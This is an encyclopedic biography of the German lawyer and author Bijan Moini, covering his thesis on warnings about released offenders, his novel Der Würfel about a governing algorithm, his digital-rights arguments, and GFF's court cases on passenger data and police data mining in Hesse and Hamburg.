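# Bijan Moini: German civil-rights lawyer and author

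## Legal training, commercial practice and the move to civil-rights work, 1984 to 2018

Bijan Moini (born 1984) is a German lawyer and author who left commercial practice to bring court cases over fundamental rights. He wrote the 2019 novel *Der Würfel*, in which an algorithm runs Germany, and became legal director of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin non-profit. According to the news report *GFF-Gutachter bemängelt Verfassungsschutz-Prüfung der AfD* (2026), he also headed the GFF team behind a legal opinion on whether the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) is unconstitutional. Alexander Wallasch's *Bijan Moini* (2026), a hostile opinion piece by the lawyer Dirk Schmitz, reports that Moini became a partner in the law firm Quadflieg Moini on 1 October 2026. Biographies that give his GFF title may predate the move.

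### GFF and the law it works with

GFF, in English the Society for Civil Rights, has gone to court over fundamental rights since 2015. *Jobs*, published by GFF, lists data protection, access to information, equal rights and the defence of democracy among GFF's fields. GFF has a team in Berlin and more than 5,000 supporting members. Its opponents include the state and large companies.

Its method is strategic litigation, which means bringing selected cases to win rulings that change the law for many people besides the claimant. A strategic litigator usually starts with a legal question, such as whether a new surveillance power is lawful, rather than with a client's problem, as in ordinary practice. The litigator then looks for people whom the law affects and whose circumstances raise the question clearly. The drawbacks are that cases take years and that a defeat in a high court can entrench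 the rule the claimant challenged.

In Germany the most powerful tool for such work is the constitutional complaint, which lets anyone claim before the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe that the state has violated their rights under the Basic Law, the country's constitution. Many complaints fail before the judges reach the substance. The choice of complainant matters a great deal, because complainants must show that the violation may affect them personally, at present and directly. They must also normally have tried the ordinary courts first. Someone who challenges a statute directly has one year from the day it takes effect. Because the targets of secret surveillance rarely learn of it, the court lets complainants argue that the measure will probably reach them.

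Constitutional complaints often succeed only in part. In a case about the police law of the north-eastern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) added a condition to one police power, allowing officers to use it only when a sufficiently concrete danger threatens a legal interest of considerable weight. The court rejected the rest of the complaint. It ordered the state to refund half the necessary costs of three complainants and a fifth of the costs of two others, a rough indication of how much each had won.

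Much of GFF's work, and of Moini's, relies on the right to informational self-determination, which is the right to decide, in principle, who may collect and use one's personal data. The Basic Law does not mention this right. The Federal Constitutional Court developed it in December 1983 in its judgment on a planned national census. The census statute required residents to fill in a questionnaire and let authorities check the answers against local population registers and pass data on to other offices. The court upheld the census itself but struck down the rules on comparing and passing on the data.

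The judges derived the right from two articles of the Basic Law, on human dignity and on the free development of one's personality. They reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will start to adapt their behaviour, and may stay away from a meeting or a citizens' group for fear that someone is keeping a record. The court added that no piece of data is trivial under automatic processing, since a computer can link harmless entries into a revealing picture. The state may restrict the right, but it needs a clear statute, a defined purpose and a proportionate rule.

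### Study and clerkship

Moini was born near Karlsruhe, according to German Stories' *Bijan Moini*, and studied law and political science in Munich and Paris. He told Jährig, in *Wir brauchen neue Grundrechte*, a May 2022 profile for the Reutlingen newspaper GEA, that he chose law because he wanted to become a diplomat and someone had told him that diplomats study law. He gave up that plan after an internship at the German embassy in Beijing during the 2008 Olympic Games because he felt that something was missing from the work, but he kept what he called "a love of the law".

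German law graduates who want to practise must complete a clerkship of about two years, the *Referendariat*, in the courts, in public administration and with a practising lawyer. They may spend part of it abroad. Moini did his clerkship in Berlin and Hong Kong, according to GFF's biography of him, *Bijan Moini*, and Hong Kong was presumably his foreign posting.

The sources disagree about where he took his doctorate. Jährig puts it in Hong Kong and Berlin, whereas GFF connects those cities only with the clerkship. The title page of the thesis shows that the law faculty of Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich accepted it in 2013. Moini signed the preface in Berlin in April of that year, so he may well have done some of the writing away from Munich. The likeliest explanation for the newspaper's version is that two neighbouring lines of a CV were merged.

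### The doctoral thesis: may the state warn the public about released offenders?

His supervisor was Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court. The subject came out of a political demand, raised in Germany every few years, for an *Internetpranger* (internet pillory) for sex offenders. Moini (2013) traces the history of this demand in *Staatliche Warnungen vor entlassenen Straftätern* (State Warnings about Released Offenders). In February 2006 Günther Beckstein, then Bavaria's interior minister, announced a check on whether the authorities could lawfully tell the public more about repeat sex offenders. Sven Petke, a politician in Brandenburg, called for an internet pillory in 2007 after the murder of a nine-year-old from Leipzig. Rainer Wendt, the head of a police union, took up the idea in August 2010 and July 2011.

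Wendt's intervention followed a December 2009 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights against Germany over preventive detention. Preventive detention keeps offenders locked up after they have served their sentence because courts still consider them dangerous. Germany had to free some long-term detainees at short notice. According to the lawyer Glauch (2015), in *Bijan Moini*, a review of the thesis, officials and politicians warned the public about the men, journalists waited outside their homes, and protests by neighbours helped drive them from one lodging to the next.

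Supporters of a register could point to the United States, where every state registers released sex offenders and discloses their data to some degree, in some places on a public website. The disclosure is meant to help people living nearby protect themselves, but Moini notes that its effectiveness is disputed. The German justice and interior ministries rejected Wendt's proposal in 2010. Moini still expected the issue to become more pressing, because in May 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court had itself declared the rules on preventive detention incompatible with the Basic Law.

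Biographical notes usually describe Moini's thesis as a study of registers for sex offenders, but he examined warnings about all kinds of offender and in every form, from an open website to a confidential answer to a single enquirer. He saw this broader scope as a first step towards a more rational debate. In the preface, he explains why he spent some 250 pages on the rights of people whom hardly anyone wants to defend. A democratic majority can do whatever it likes unless it has set limits on itself, he writes, and the limits in the Basic Law protect outcasts and even dangerous people as well as the poor and the weak.

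Moini first argues that parliament would have to pass a law before the state could issue warnings about released prisoners. The courts had allowed the federal government to inform the public about contaminated wine and new religious movements without a specific law, on the view that such statements affect rights only indirectly. Moini does not think this reasoning applies to released prisoners, because a scheme of warnings about them would be systematic and would have the same effect on the person concerned as a direct order.

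He then sets out what such a law would have to weigh. On one side stand the safety of potential victims and the public's wish for security. On the other stand several rights of the offender:

- **Resocialisation**, the right to a real chance of returning to society. In a decision on electronic tags, the Bundesverfassungsgericht described it as protection against isolation and stigma that threaten to make reintegration much harder.
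- **Informational self-determination**, since the state would be handing out personal data.
- **Personal honour.** A conviction damages it, but in Moini's view serving the sentence repairs some of the damage, and a warning undoes the repair.
- **Life and bodily integrity**, because neighbours may turn violent. He ends up not holding the state responsible for deliberate attacks by private people.
- **Human dignity**, which a pillory used as a punishment would violate outright.

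Because of that last point, it matters whether a warning counts as punishment. If it does, the Basic Law forbids the state to impose it retroactively or to add it to a sentence for the same offence, and a register could not cover people already convicted. The US Supreme Court had split on the same issue. The majority treated registration as a preventive measure, and Justices Stevens, Ginsburg and Breyer dissented. Moini's test is whether the authorities make an individual forecast of how dangerous a person is. If they do, a warning can count as prevention, but a register that lists everyone with a certain conviction cannot be defended this way because it involves no such forecast.

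Even a preventive warning must be proportionate, which in German law means that it serves a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and does not burden the individual out of proportion to its benefit. The necessity requirement is hard to meet because courts can already place released offenders under supervision, forbid them certain activities and order them to wear an electronic tag. A warning is unlawful if those measures would protect people equally well. For cases where they would not, Moini examines who may be the subject of a warning, who receives it, and what procedure, form and duration apply.

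His conclusion is a qualified yes that rules out an open internet register. Glauch reports that Moini, drawing on a scheme in the United Kingdom, proposes a "passive" system in which the authorities disclose information only on request and only after checking that disclosure is appropriate. A judge would have to approve each warning, and the offender would have a right to a hearing. To address the hardest practical objection, that nobody can control a warning once it is out, he would make it an offence to pass the information on without permission. He considers sex offenders the most suitable group for such a scheme because most of their victims come from their close social circle, so the state can identify the few people who need to know. The British scheme covers only people convicted of child abuse, but he does not think the Basic Law requires that restriction.

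Glauch finds the study convincing on the whole and recommends it to defence lawyers whose clients have left prison, but he raises three objections. First, Moini distinguishes the pillory as a punishment from a mere "pillorying effect" without making clear what follows from this. Second, Moini recommends the electronic tag as a milder alternative without discussing the objections to tagging. Third, he says too little about how the judge's approval would work in practice. The third objection is the most serious because the proposal relies so heavily on the judge. The second was weakened somewhat by the Bundesverfassungsgericht's decision on electronic tags, which held that automatically recording only a person's whereabouts, for a defined purpose, does not amount to impermissible round-the-clock surveillance.

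### Three years in a commercial firm

After the clerkship, Moini worked for three years at a Berlin firm. The firm focused on commercial law and litigation, according to CCC's *Bijan Moini*, a speaker biography from the 2019 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. He left before he began volunteering for GFF in May 2017, so he must have joined the firm in 2014 or earlier.

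Moini helped to set up a practice at the firm that advised asylum seekers free of charge. He was therefore working on individual rights against the state before he had any link with GFF.

He also took part in his firm's trial of a program that could find and assess particular clauses in contracts, as he told Jährig in 2022. This is routine, well-paid work in commercial practice. Before a company changes hands, for example, the buyer's lawyers may read hundreds of its contracts to find terms that would let a supplier or a lender withdraw. Moini recalled wondering what happens in a world where artificial intelligence replaces what people do, and the idea for *Der Würfel* grew out of that question.

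It is less clear how far the trial explains his resignation. Jährig writes that a future shaped by AI frightened Moini so much that he gave notice, but Moini's quoted words are milder and describe a question that occupied his mind. The plainer account in German Stories is that he resigned when the idea for the novel came to him and then devoted himself to writing. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but the description of his fear is the journalist's, and Moini was recalling events from at least five years earlier.

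### From volunteer to employee at GFF

After resigning, Moini worked on his novel. In May 2017 he began volunteering for GFF, which was then about two years old. It hired him as an in-house lawyer in March 2018, a year before the novel came out, and he took charge of its legal team in autumn 2021.

The post suited his training well. His doctorate had covered the case law on informational self-determination and on when the state needs a statute to interfere with someone's rights, and three years in a litigation practice had taught him how to run a case. At the firm he had worked on individual clients' affairs, but GFF, he told Jährig, wants to improve as much as possible for as many people as possible.

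## The novel Der Würfel and his public arguments on AI and digital rights, 2019 to 2025

Moini's novel *Der Würfel*, about 400 pages long, grew out of the question that had occurred to him while he was testing contract software. Atrium released it on 15 March 2019, according to the bookseller jpc's page for the book, which carries the publisher's description. *Würfel* means both "cube" and "die" in German, so the title refers to both the algorithm that runs the country and the die the hero uses against it.

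### A bargain of data for provision

The novel is set in Germany in the near future. A perfect algorithm, the Cube, governs the country, and most people live well under it. Frankfurt Rights' *The Cube*, a catalogue entry for foreign publishers, lists the benefits as a basic income for all, a life without worries and an end to crime, because the Cube stops offences before they happen. In return, the Cube collects even the most intimate data, and predictability is the most valuable thing a person can offer society.

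The Cube pays everyone a basic income, but people who disclose more about themselves receive more, as Jährig explains in his 2022 profile. Secrecy therefore costs people money, and this loss is hardest on those with no other income, so nobody has to force them to give up their data.

A court judges an act that someone has committed, and the accused can dispute the evidence. To prevent crimes, the Cube stops people before they have done anything, so nobody can find out afterwards whether its forecast was right. Moini knew a milder form of this problem from his doctoral thesis, though there the forecasts concerned individual released prisoners rather than everybody.

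Moini makes the algorithm perfect, which rules out the easiest objections to it: real systems make mistakes and can treat whole groups unfairly because of flaws in their data. A critic of the Cube has to explain what is wrong with a system that works. The Cube also has real benefits, since it removes much of the poverty and violence that make people unfree in the most ordinary sense.

Moini presents the case against the Cube through Taso, a 28-year-old who is one of the few rebels. Taso makes all his decisions by throwing dice or tossing a coin, so that the Cube cannot learn his preferences and thoughts. The novel's word for such people is *Gaukler*, which Frankfurt Rights translates as "trickster". Taso is lonely but not unhappy. Then Dalia visits him. She has run away from a sect that rejects progress, and she wants nothing more than a life in the Cube's world. Taso falls for her just as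 the resistance wants to win him over, and he has to choose between his ideals and what may be an ideal world.

Dalia keeps the book from being a simple warning. She has lived without the Cube and prefers life with it, so her contentment is harder to dismiss than that of people who grew up with it and know nothing else. For her the Cube is an escape from a community that presumably left her few choices. If Taso told her she had misunderstood her own interests, he would be claiming to know them better than she does, which is close to what he dislikes about the Cube.

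According to jpc, the novel won the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis 2020 for the best German-language novel and the SERAPH 2020 for the best debut. Both prizes are for genre fiction (the SERAPH covers fantastic literature in general), so they are better evidence of its standing among science fiction readers than of its reception by general literary critics. Jährig calls it a bestseller but gives no sales figures.

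### What Taso's coin can hide

Taso's method works, within limits that a small calculation makes clear. Suppose that he would normally drink coffee on nine mornings out of ten and tea on the tenth. An observer who guesses "coffee" every day will be right 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that he tosses a fair coin instead, heads for coffee and tails for tea. Whatever the observer guesses, the coin agrees with the guess half the time. If the observer says "coffee" with probability *p*, the chance of a correct guess is

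$$p \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-p) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every value of *p*. More data about Taso's past and more computing power make no difference, as long as the observer has to guess before the coin lands. With a die and six options the best possible accuracy falls to one in six, and the chance of guessing ten coin tosses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

But Taso has to choose the options he tosses between. If a café offered 64 drinks, an observer who knew nothing about him would need six yes-or-no answers to identify his drink, because halving 64 six times leaves one. An observer who knew that Taso only ever tosses between coffee and tea would need just one. So the coin toss hides only one of the six answers, because his choice of options reveals the rest.

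Taso could avoid revealing his taste by giving all 64 drinks an equal chance, but then he would hardly ever get the coffee he likes. If he instead drinks coffee on a throw of one to five and tea on a six, he gets coffee more often, but an observer can guess his choice correctly five times out of six. He can therefore hide a preference only to the extent that he stops acting on it. This is a serious drawback for someone who rebels in the name of freedom, since most people value freedom because it allows them to do what they want.

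For some purposes the Cube would not need to know each individual choice. Over a hundred mornings a fair coin produces about fifty coffees, and roughly 95 per cent of the time the number is between 40 and 60, which is accurate enough for ordering supplies. Choosing by coin also makes Taso stand out among people with habits, so it hides his wishes but reveals that he is hiding them. The method doesn't protect him if the Cube decides which drinks the café stocks, because the coin can only choose among those.

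### From prediction to manipulation: *Rettet die Freiheit!*

Moini followed his novel with *Rettet die Freiheit!*, a short polemic that Atrium published in 2020. Apple Books lists the English edition, *Save Our Freedom: A Wake-Up Call in Digital Times*, at 80 pages, with a publication date of 23 February 2021. There is also a Chinese translation, and a book podcast featured it. The Goethe-Institut's handout for the episode, *拯救我們的自由*, reprints the passage in which Moini defines freedom.

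Moini starts from the rights lawyers usually have in mind, such as freedom of speech and of assembly. He writes that a state's respect for these rights is necessary for true freedom but not sufficient. People must also be able to use their rights, and someone who spends every waking hour finding food has little use for a right to demonstrate. He draws here on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom the "freedom to be free" requires freedom from want.

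Moini adds that in the digital age, people must first be able to form a will of their own, which means being "free from manipulation". He believes that this freedom is under heavy attack from several directions, mostly unnoticed, and that the classic civil liberties are crumbling as a result.

The distinction explains what is wrong with the Cube in Moini's novel. The Cube provides freedom from want more completely than any real state, but it endangers the later condition, because a system that knows everyone's intimate thoughts and sets the price of keeping them private is well placed to shape what people want.

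The rest of the book's case is political. In its summary of *Save Our Freedom*, the American distributor Simon & Schuster says that the number of countries where people can live freely is falling for the first time in decades, that we could lose our own freedoms too, and that the fault may be ours because we give them up voluntarily. Moini then proposes practical ways to fight back. The claim about countries fits the record of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights around the world and that by 2021 had counted fifteen consecutive years with more declines than improvements. However, that record only weakly supports the argument about manipulation, because much of the decline came from coups, rigged elections and the jailing of opponents, rather than from people giving up their freedom online.

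In May 2022, Moini explained to Jährig how the manipulation works in practice. The more data people reveal, the better an AI can predict their behaviour. No AI could yet predict exactly what he would do in five years, he said, but social networks such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok could already predict very well what he would click on next. The better the algorithm, the longer he stays on the platform and the more targeted advertising the company can show him. He thought the platforms' motive was profit, unlike that of the Cube in the novel, which looks after people.

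The menu in Taso's café helps show how predicting a person's clicks can lead to manipulating their will. A forecast changes nothing on its own, but it becomes a means of influence when the company that makes it also decides what the user sees next, as social networks do.

The strongest objection to *Rettet die Freiheit!* accepts all of this but denies that it amounts to a loss of freedom. People give up their data because they like what they get for it, and a free person may make that exchange. Dalia would agree. Based on his premises, Moini could reply that consent counts only if a person's will is their own. But parents, schools, newspapers and advertisements have always shaped what people want, so a writer could use this reply to dismiss any choice he disapproves of by calling the person's will "manipulated".

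So the argument needs a test that separates manipulation from ordinary influence. Moini's remark that the attacks go largely unnoticed suggests one. Perhaps influence becomes manipulation when it works only as long as the person is unaware of it. An open advertisement would then not be manipulation, but a feed that exploits a weakness its user does not know about would be. This test would also suggest a fairly modest remedy, making the influence visible.

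Moini's own recommendations in 2022 were moderate. He wanted a healthy balance between using technology and protecting data, and he called for the right legal framework. "I am not an enemy of technology," he told Jährig, adding that he believed technology makes us happy because it leaves more time for things we enjoy. He made these remarks six months before the release of ChatGPT, and they concern systems that predict behaviour and select content, not chatbots or software that acts on a user's behalf.

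### Jeder Mensch: six new rights for Europe

The legal framework he had in mind included new fundamental rights. Ferdinand von Schirach, a German defence lawyer and bestselling author, proposed six in his 2021 booklet *Jeder Mensch* (Every Person). His models were the American Declaration of Independence and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, which called for a society that did not yet exist. The campaign of the same name aims to add the six articles to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

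Moini held a leading position in the campaign. SILBERSALZ's *Dr. Bijan Moini*, a festival biography from 2022, names him as president of the Jeder Mensch foundation since 2020. Jährig describes him as a volunteer member of an association called Jeder Mensch e. V. Struckmeyer's *Jeder Mensch*, an interview with him for a journal of media education, introduces him as a co-organiser. The campaign may well have had both an association and a foundation. He also helped word two of the six articles. Jährig does not say which, but the two on digital matters seem most likely.

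The articles are only a sentence or two long. The table sets each demand beside the nearest rule that EU law already contains.

| Article | What it demands | Nearest existing EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A healthy and protected environment for everyone | The Charter tells the EU to pursue a high level of environmental protection but gives individuals no clear right to it |
| Digital self-determination | A right to digital self-determination, and a ban on spying on people or manipulating them | Charter rights to private life and data protection; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
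| Artificial intelligence | Algorithms that burden a person must be transparent, open to checking and fair; a human must take essential decisions | GDPR limits on fully automated decisions; the AI Act of 2024 |
| Truth | Public officials must tell the truth | No direct counterpart |
| Globalisation | Companies may offer only goods and services produced in keeping with human rights | A 2024 directive on the supply chains of large companies |
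| Court action | Anyone may sue in the European courts over systematic violations of the Charter | Individuals can challenge EU acts directly only under narrow conditions |

The article on digital self-determination resembles the German right to informational self-determination but also forbids manipulation, even when no data has been misused. This gives the "freedom from manipulation" in *Rettet die Freiheit!* a legal form.

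The article on artificial intelligence requires algorithms to be fair, transparent and verifiable, and it requires a human to take the essential decisions. A perfect algorithm like the Cube could meet the first requirement and still run the country, so only the second would stop it. The article leaves the courts to determine which decisions are essential. Refusing a loan or an asylum application surely counts, but ordering the posts in a news feed may not, even though the feed is Moini's main example of algorithmic power.

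Many lawyers will ask what the two digital articles add to existing law, and this objection is stronger today than it was in 2021. The GDPR already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read this rule broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act, which was only a proposal when the campaign began, now prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause significant harm.

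According to Struckmeyer, the campaign answers that the gaps lie in Europe's constitutions. Moini gave Jährig the same reason in 2022 when he called for fundamental rights that also take climate change and digitisation into account. Constitutional rank matters because the EU can weaken the GDPR or the AI Act through its ordinary legislative procedure, whereas a right in the Charter binds the legislature and lets judges strike down statutes. The Court of Justice did so in 2014, when it annulled the directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's connection data. But that judgment also helps the sceptics, because the existing rights to private life and data protection were enough for the court to reach it.

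Another difficulty is that the Charter does not generally bind private companies, the opponents Moini names most often. It binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law, so a ban on manipulation would apply to a social network mainly through further legislation or through courts willing to extend the Charter to companies. The sixth article would fill a clearer gap, since the Court of Justice has no counterpart to the German constitutional complaint. Such a procedure could be more useful than another right on paper to a lawyer who works with test cases, as Moini does.

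By May 2022 more than a quarter of a million people had voted for the six articles, Moini told Jährig. He also thought the EU was close to a constitutional convention and planned to bring the articles into it. The European Parliament asked for a convention in June 2022, but the governments had still not called one by November 2023, when Parliament passed detailed proposals for treaty change. Even after a successful convention, every member state would have had to ratify any change to the treaties.

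### Law as protection and law as a weapon

Moini's confidence in new rights rests on a favourable view of what older ones have achieved. His book for general readers, *Unser gutes Recht* (Hoffmann und Campe, 2021), describes how people won such things as the presumption of innocence, the right to strike and freedom of expression, according to Digitalcourage, a German digital-rights group that sells the book. Moini uses many examples to argue that the legal system is marked by justice, despite what its detractors say, because the law protects individuals against the state, the weak against the powerful and suspects against the mob.

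The suspect and the mob recall his thesis on released offenders. In a quote in GFF's biography of him, he argues that people who expect never to be suspects should still care, because the Basic Law mainly protects minorities and everyone belongs to one. His examples include football fans, women who cycle, people on welfare benefits and the sick. This is an effective appeal to self-interest, but it overlooks some large differences between these groups, since people can choose to skip a football match but can't choose to stop being sick. There is also some tension between the book's cheerful thesis and his work as a lawyer. GFF brings cases because legislatures keep passing laws that violate rights, and a history built around successes can make the protection look more reliable than it is.

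Moini's next novel, *2033*, which Apple Books lists under 2025, centres on the trial of an opposition politician rather than an all-knowing algorithm. According to *"2033" Roman*, Rausgegangen's announcement of a public reading in Bremerhaven, a far-right party called AUFSTAND (uprising) holds the chancellorship. The secretary general of REFORM, the only opposition party left, is accused of being behind a bomb attack on AUFSTAND's headquarters, and a young lawyer, Marie Wigand, assists her boss in the trial. A conviction could lead to a ban on REFORM, which would leave AUFSTAND free to abolish the Basic Law.

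The plot uses real German law. The federal government, among other bodies, can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party, and members of parliament who belong to a banned party lose their seats. The Basic Law includes this procedure to protect democracy from its enemies. In Moini's novel those enemies already govern, and they can turn it against the last party that opposes them. In spring 2025, the year he published the novel, Moini took charge of the opinion on whether the AfD is unconstitutional.

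Schirach endorsed *2033*, saying that readers' world would be different afterwards. He and Moini had worked together on Jeder Mensch, so the endorsement counts as a friend's recommendation. The two novels differ most in how people lose their freedom. In *Der Würfel*, citizens gradually trade it for comfort, and many would do so again, whereas in *2033* a government tries to take it through a criminal trial, and a good defence lawyer might still prevent that loss.

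## Litigation at GFF on passenger data and police data mining, 2018 to 2026

Moini joined GFF's staff in March 2018, two months before airlines in Germany had to start sending passengers' booking data to the police. He promoted GFF's campaign against that scheme and later represented a complainant in the case that set limits on police data mining.

### From legal counsel to Legal Director

The sources don't show when Moini became Legal Director. The Chaos Communication Congress's speaker page listed him as GFF's legal counsel in December 2019. His GFF biography calls him Legal Director but gives a date only for when he began leading the legal team, in autumn 2021. GFF co-founder Ulf Buermeyer, a former Berlin judge, lists himself in his *CV* as Legal Director from October 2020 to May 2023. So for about a year and a half, Moini led the legal team while Buermeyer was Legal Director.

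Moini and Buermeyer may have shared the title of Legal Director. GFF's *Jahresbericht 2025*, its annual report, lists both Moini and his colleague Sarah Lincoln as Legal Director, so two people can hold the title at once. It seems more likely that Moini ran the team under Buermeyer and took over the title when Buermeyer gave it up in May 2023.

Moini's job combined management with casework. GFF divides its cases into three areas (democratic freedoms, digital freedom and equal rights), each with its own head and lawyers who coordinate the cases. Moini could also represent complainants himself. GFF offered him to journalists as an expert on police and intelligence powers, data protection, and law and algorithms. By the end of 2025, GFF had 38 salaried staff and had started more than 100 proceedings in ten years. It counts 75 per cent of the court decisions in them as successes.

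### What airlines hand over

A passenger name record (PNR) is the booking data that an airline holds on a traveller. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to pass these records to the authorities. In Germany they go to a central unit at the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA), and the duty covers flights within the EU as well as those to and from non-EU countries, according to Wahl (2019), in *Collection of PNR Data Under Judicial Scrutiny in Germany*.

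*What is the EU PNR Directive?*, by GFF's campaign partner, the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, explains that a passenger's record can include hotel, rental car and credit card details as well as the flight. Airlines send the record once before the flight and once after arrival. After six months the authorities mask the passenger's name, but the directive lets them keep the record for five years.

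The BKA can check the records against police search databases to find people the police are already looking for. It can also check them against patterns, which are combinations of features that investigators associate with a type of crime. A drug courier, for example, might book late, pay in cash and return the next day. Someone the police had never heard of can become a suspect by matching a pattern, and innocent travellers may match it too.

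False matches are a serious problem here because almost everyone on a plane is innocent. Let *b* be the share of travellers whom the police have good reason to stop, *s* the share of those people whom the system flags, and *f* the share of all other travellers whom it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged people who really are of interest is then

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million passengers are of interest, and that the system flags 99 per cent of them and one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 990 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged passengers would be a correct match. Halving the rate of wrong flags would still leave about 50 wrong matches for every correct one.

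The real figures were less extreme but still poor. The EU's Court of Justice noted in its 2022 judgment on the directive that at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were found to be false matches when officials reviewed them. This review is meant to catch such errors and does catch many, but an official can clear an innocent passenger only by looking into their affairs.

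### The route to Luxembourg

Only the Court of Justice in Luxembourg can declare an EU directive invalid, so GFF could not simply take this case to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. An individual usually reaches the Luxembourg court by suing in a national court and persuading the judge to refer the question. In May 2019 GFF announced lawsuits in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, where the BKA has its headquarters, and in several civil courts.

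One of the claimants was Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official. His lawyers provisionally valued his claim at 5,000 euros in De Capitani's *Complaint and Application for a Temporary Injunction* (2019), although the case could affect every air passenger in the EU. His counsel were Reiner Geulen and Remo Klinger of a Berlin law firm, not Moini, and they signed the complaint. Their firm also wrote the claimants' submission to the Court of Justice, Geulen & Klinger's *Stellungnahme zu den verbundenen Ersuchen um Vorabentscheidung C-215/20 und C-220/20* (2020).

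The plan worked quickly, and a Cologne court referred the question in January 2020, as GFF reported in an article for Liberties, a European network of civil-rights groups. Wahl (2020) reports in *German Court Asks CJEU about Compatibility of PNR Legislation* that the Wiesbaden court followed with two references, one about flights leaving the EU and one about flights within it.

Moini presented the campaign at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2019, in a talk titled "#NoPNR – Let's kill the next Data Retention Law". The title alludes to the telecoms data directive that the Court of Justice had annulled in 2014. Both schemes collect data on everyone, without suspicion, in case it proves useful later. GFF relied on the same rights as in the 2014 case, to private life and data protection.

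The comparison with data retention is weaker for border crossings, because states have always checked who crosses their borders but have no similar tradition of recording whom people telephone. In 2017 the Court of Justice had objected to a passenger-data agreement with Canada, but it did not reject systematic checks on arriving passengers as such. The argument from data retention was therefore strongest for flights within the EU, where passengers mostly cross no controlled border.

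### The 2022 ruling and its effect in Germany

On 21 June 2022, in a case from Belgium, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but limited the powers it grants to what is strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Nach Ansicht des Gerichtshofs erfordert die Achtung der Grundrechte eine Beschränkung* (2022). A member state may process data from all flights within the EU only if it faces a terrorist threat that is real and either present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must limit processing to selected routes or airports for which it has concrete indications. The court also ruled out self-learning software for the pattern checks and did not allow states to keep every passenger's data for the full five years.

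The ruling was a considerable success for the German claimants, because Germany had been collecting data on all flights within the EU. In December 2022 the Wiesbaden court applied it and found that the BKA had processed claimants' data unlawfully. The Bundestag's research service noted that the authorities must interpret German law in line with the ruling even before parliament amends the law.

That change has been slow to come. In July 2026, an airline industry association's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Gesetz zur Änderung von Vorschriften über die Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten* (2024), still described the amendment as a future bill. The association feared that new rules would make it more complicated for airlines to record and send the data.

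### How Hesse joined its police files

Police data mining uses software that links and searches separate police databases to find connections or suspects. The state of Hesse bought such a program, Gotham, from the American company Palantir in 2017 and called it hessenDATA. Hesse did not pass a specific law for it until 2018. The government cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had revealed how poorly information was shared between police systems.

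The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes the data the platform used. Three databases fed it automatically: a police information system with law-enforcement data, a collection of data for future investigations, and the case management system, in which officers record their daily work. The police also analysed the contents of seized phones, data from telephone surveillance, and lists of phones that had connected to a particular mobile mast. They could add data from other states or, with a court order, from social networks. The platform had no direct connection to the internet and used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

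The case management system brought in data on many people who were not suspected of anything, including witnesses, people who had reported a crime and drivers involved in accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in the data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since anyone on file was by definition involved. One request for phone mast data could add about 100,000 items. About 2,100 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

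Hamburg adopted nearly the same legal wording in 2019 but had not yet used the power. Both statutes let the police analyse data to avert a danger to certain important interests. They also let the police do so before any specific danger had arisen, as a precaution against listed serious offences. In Hesse, 12,000 of the 14,000 cases were precautionary.

### "Classical police work" and the court's answer

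The states' main defence was that the software only links data the police already hold lawfully, a point Hesse had made in the explanatory memorandum to its bill. At the hearing in December 2022, the two governments presented the analysis as classical police work with "more power", according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. The argument has some merit, because detectives have always compared files and it would make no sense to forbid them to notice that the same car appears in two of them.

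The court accepted much of it. It saw nothing unusual in the police reusing what they know, and it agreed that the software served a legitimate aim and could find things that milder methods would miss. But it held that even when the police have lawfully collected data for one purpose, each further use is a new interference with informational self-determination and needs its own justification. For example, the police need a separate justification to use the address a witness left after an accident in a drugs investigation.

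The judges added that purpose limitation may not be enough when software analyses the data. The principle dates from a time when people read the files themselves, and their working hours limited what they could find out. Police forces buy analysis software to overcome that limit. The software can, for example, produce a profile of a person's movements and relationships that no single file contained. The court therefore treated the analysis as a potential interference in its own right, which can be more serious than the original collection of the data.

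The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), sets out a sliding scale in which the seriousness of an interference with rights depends on what the law allows. The key term, "identifiable danger", requires more than general police experience. The police must at least be able to say what kind of incident is foreseeable, or point to a person whose conduct makes an attack likely.

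| What the law allows the software to do | What the police need before using it |
|---|---|
| Search almost any data by almost any method | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb or liberty |
| Search limited data by limited methods, so that the intrusion is clearly smaller | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if a particularly weighty interest is at stake |
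| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only identify dangerous places | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

The two statutes belonged in the first row because they set almost no limits on data or methods, yet let the police act long before there was an identifiable danger. They required a "justified individual case", but Hesse's interior minister had once said this could mean a whole project. The states could not rely on purpose limitation to narrow the search either, because everyone at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling data by origin. Officers therefore could not reliably filter out material from the most intrusive kinds of surveillance.

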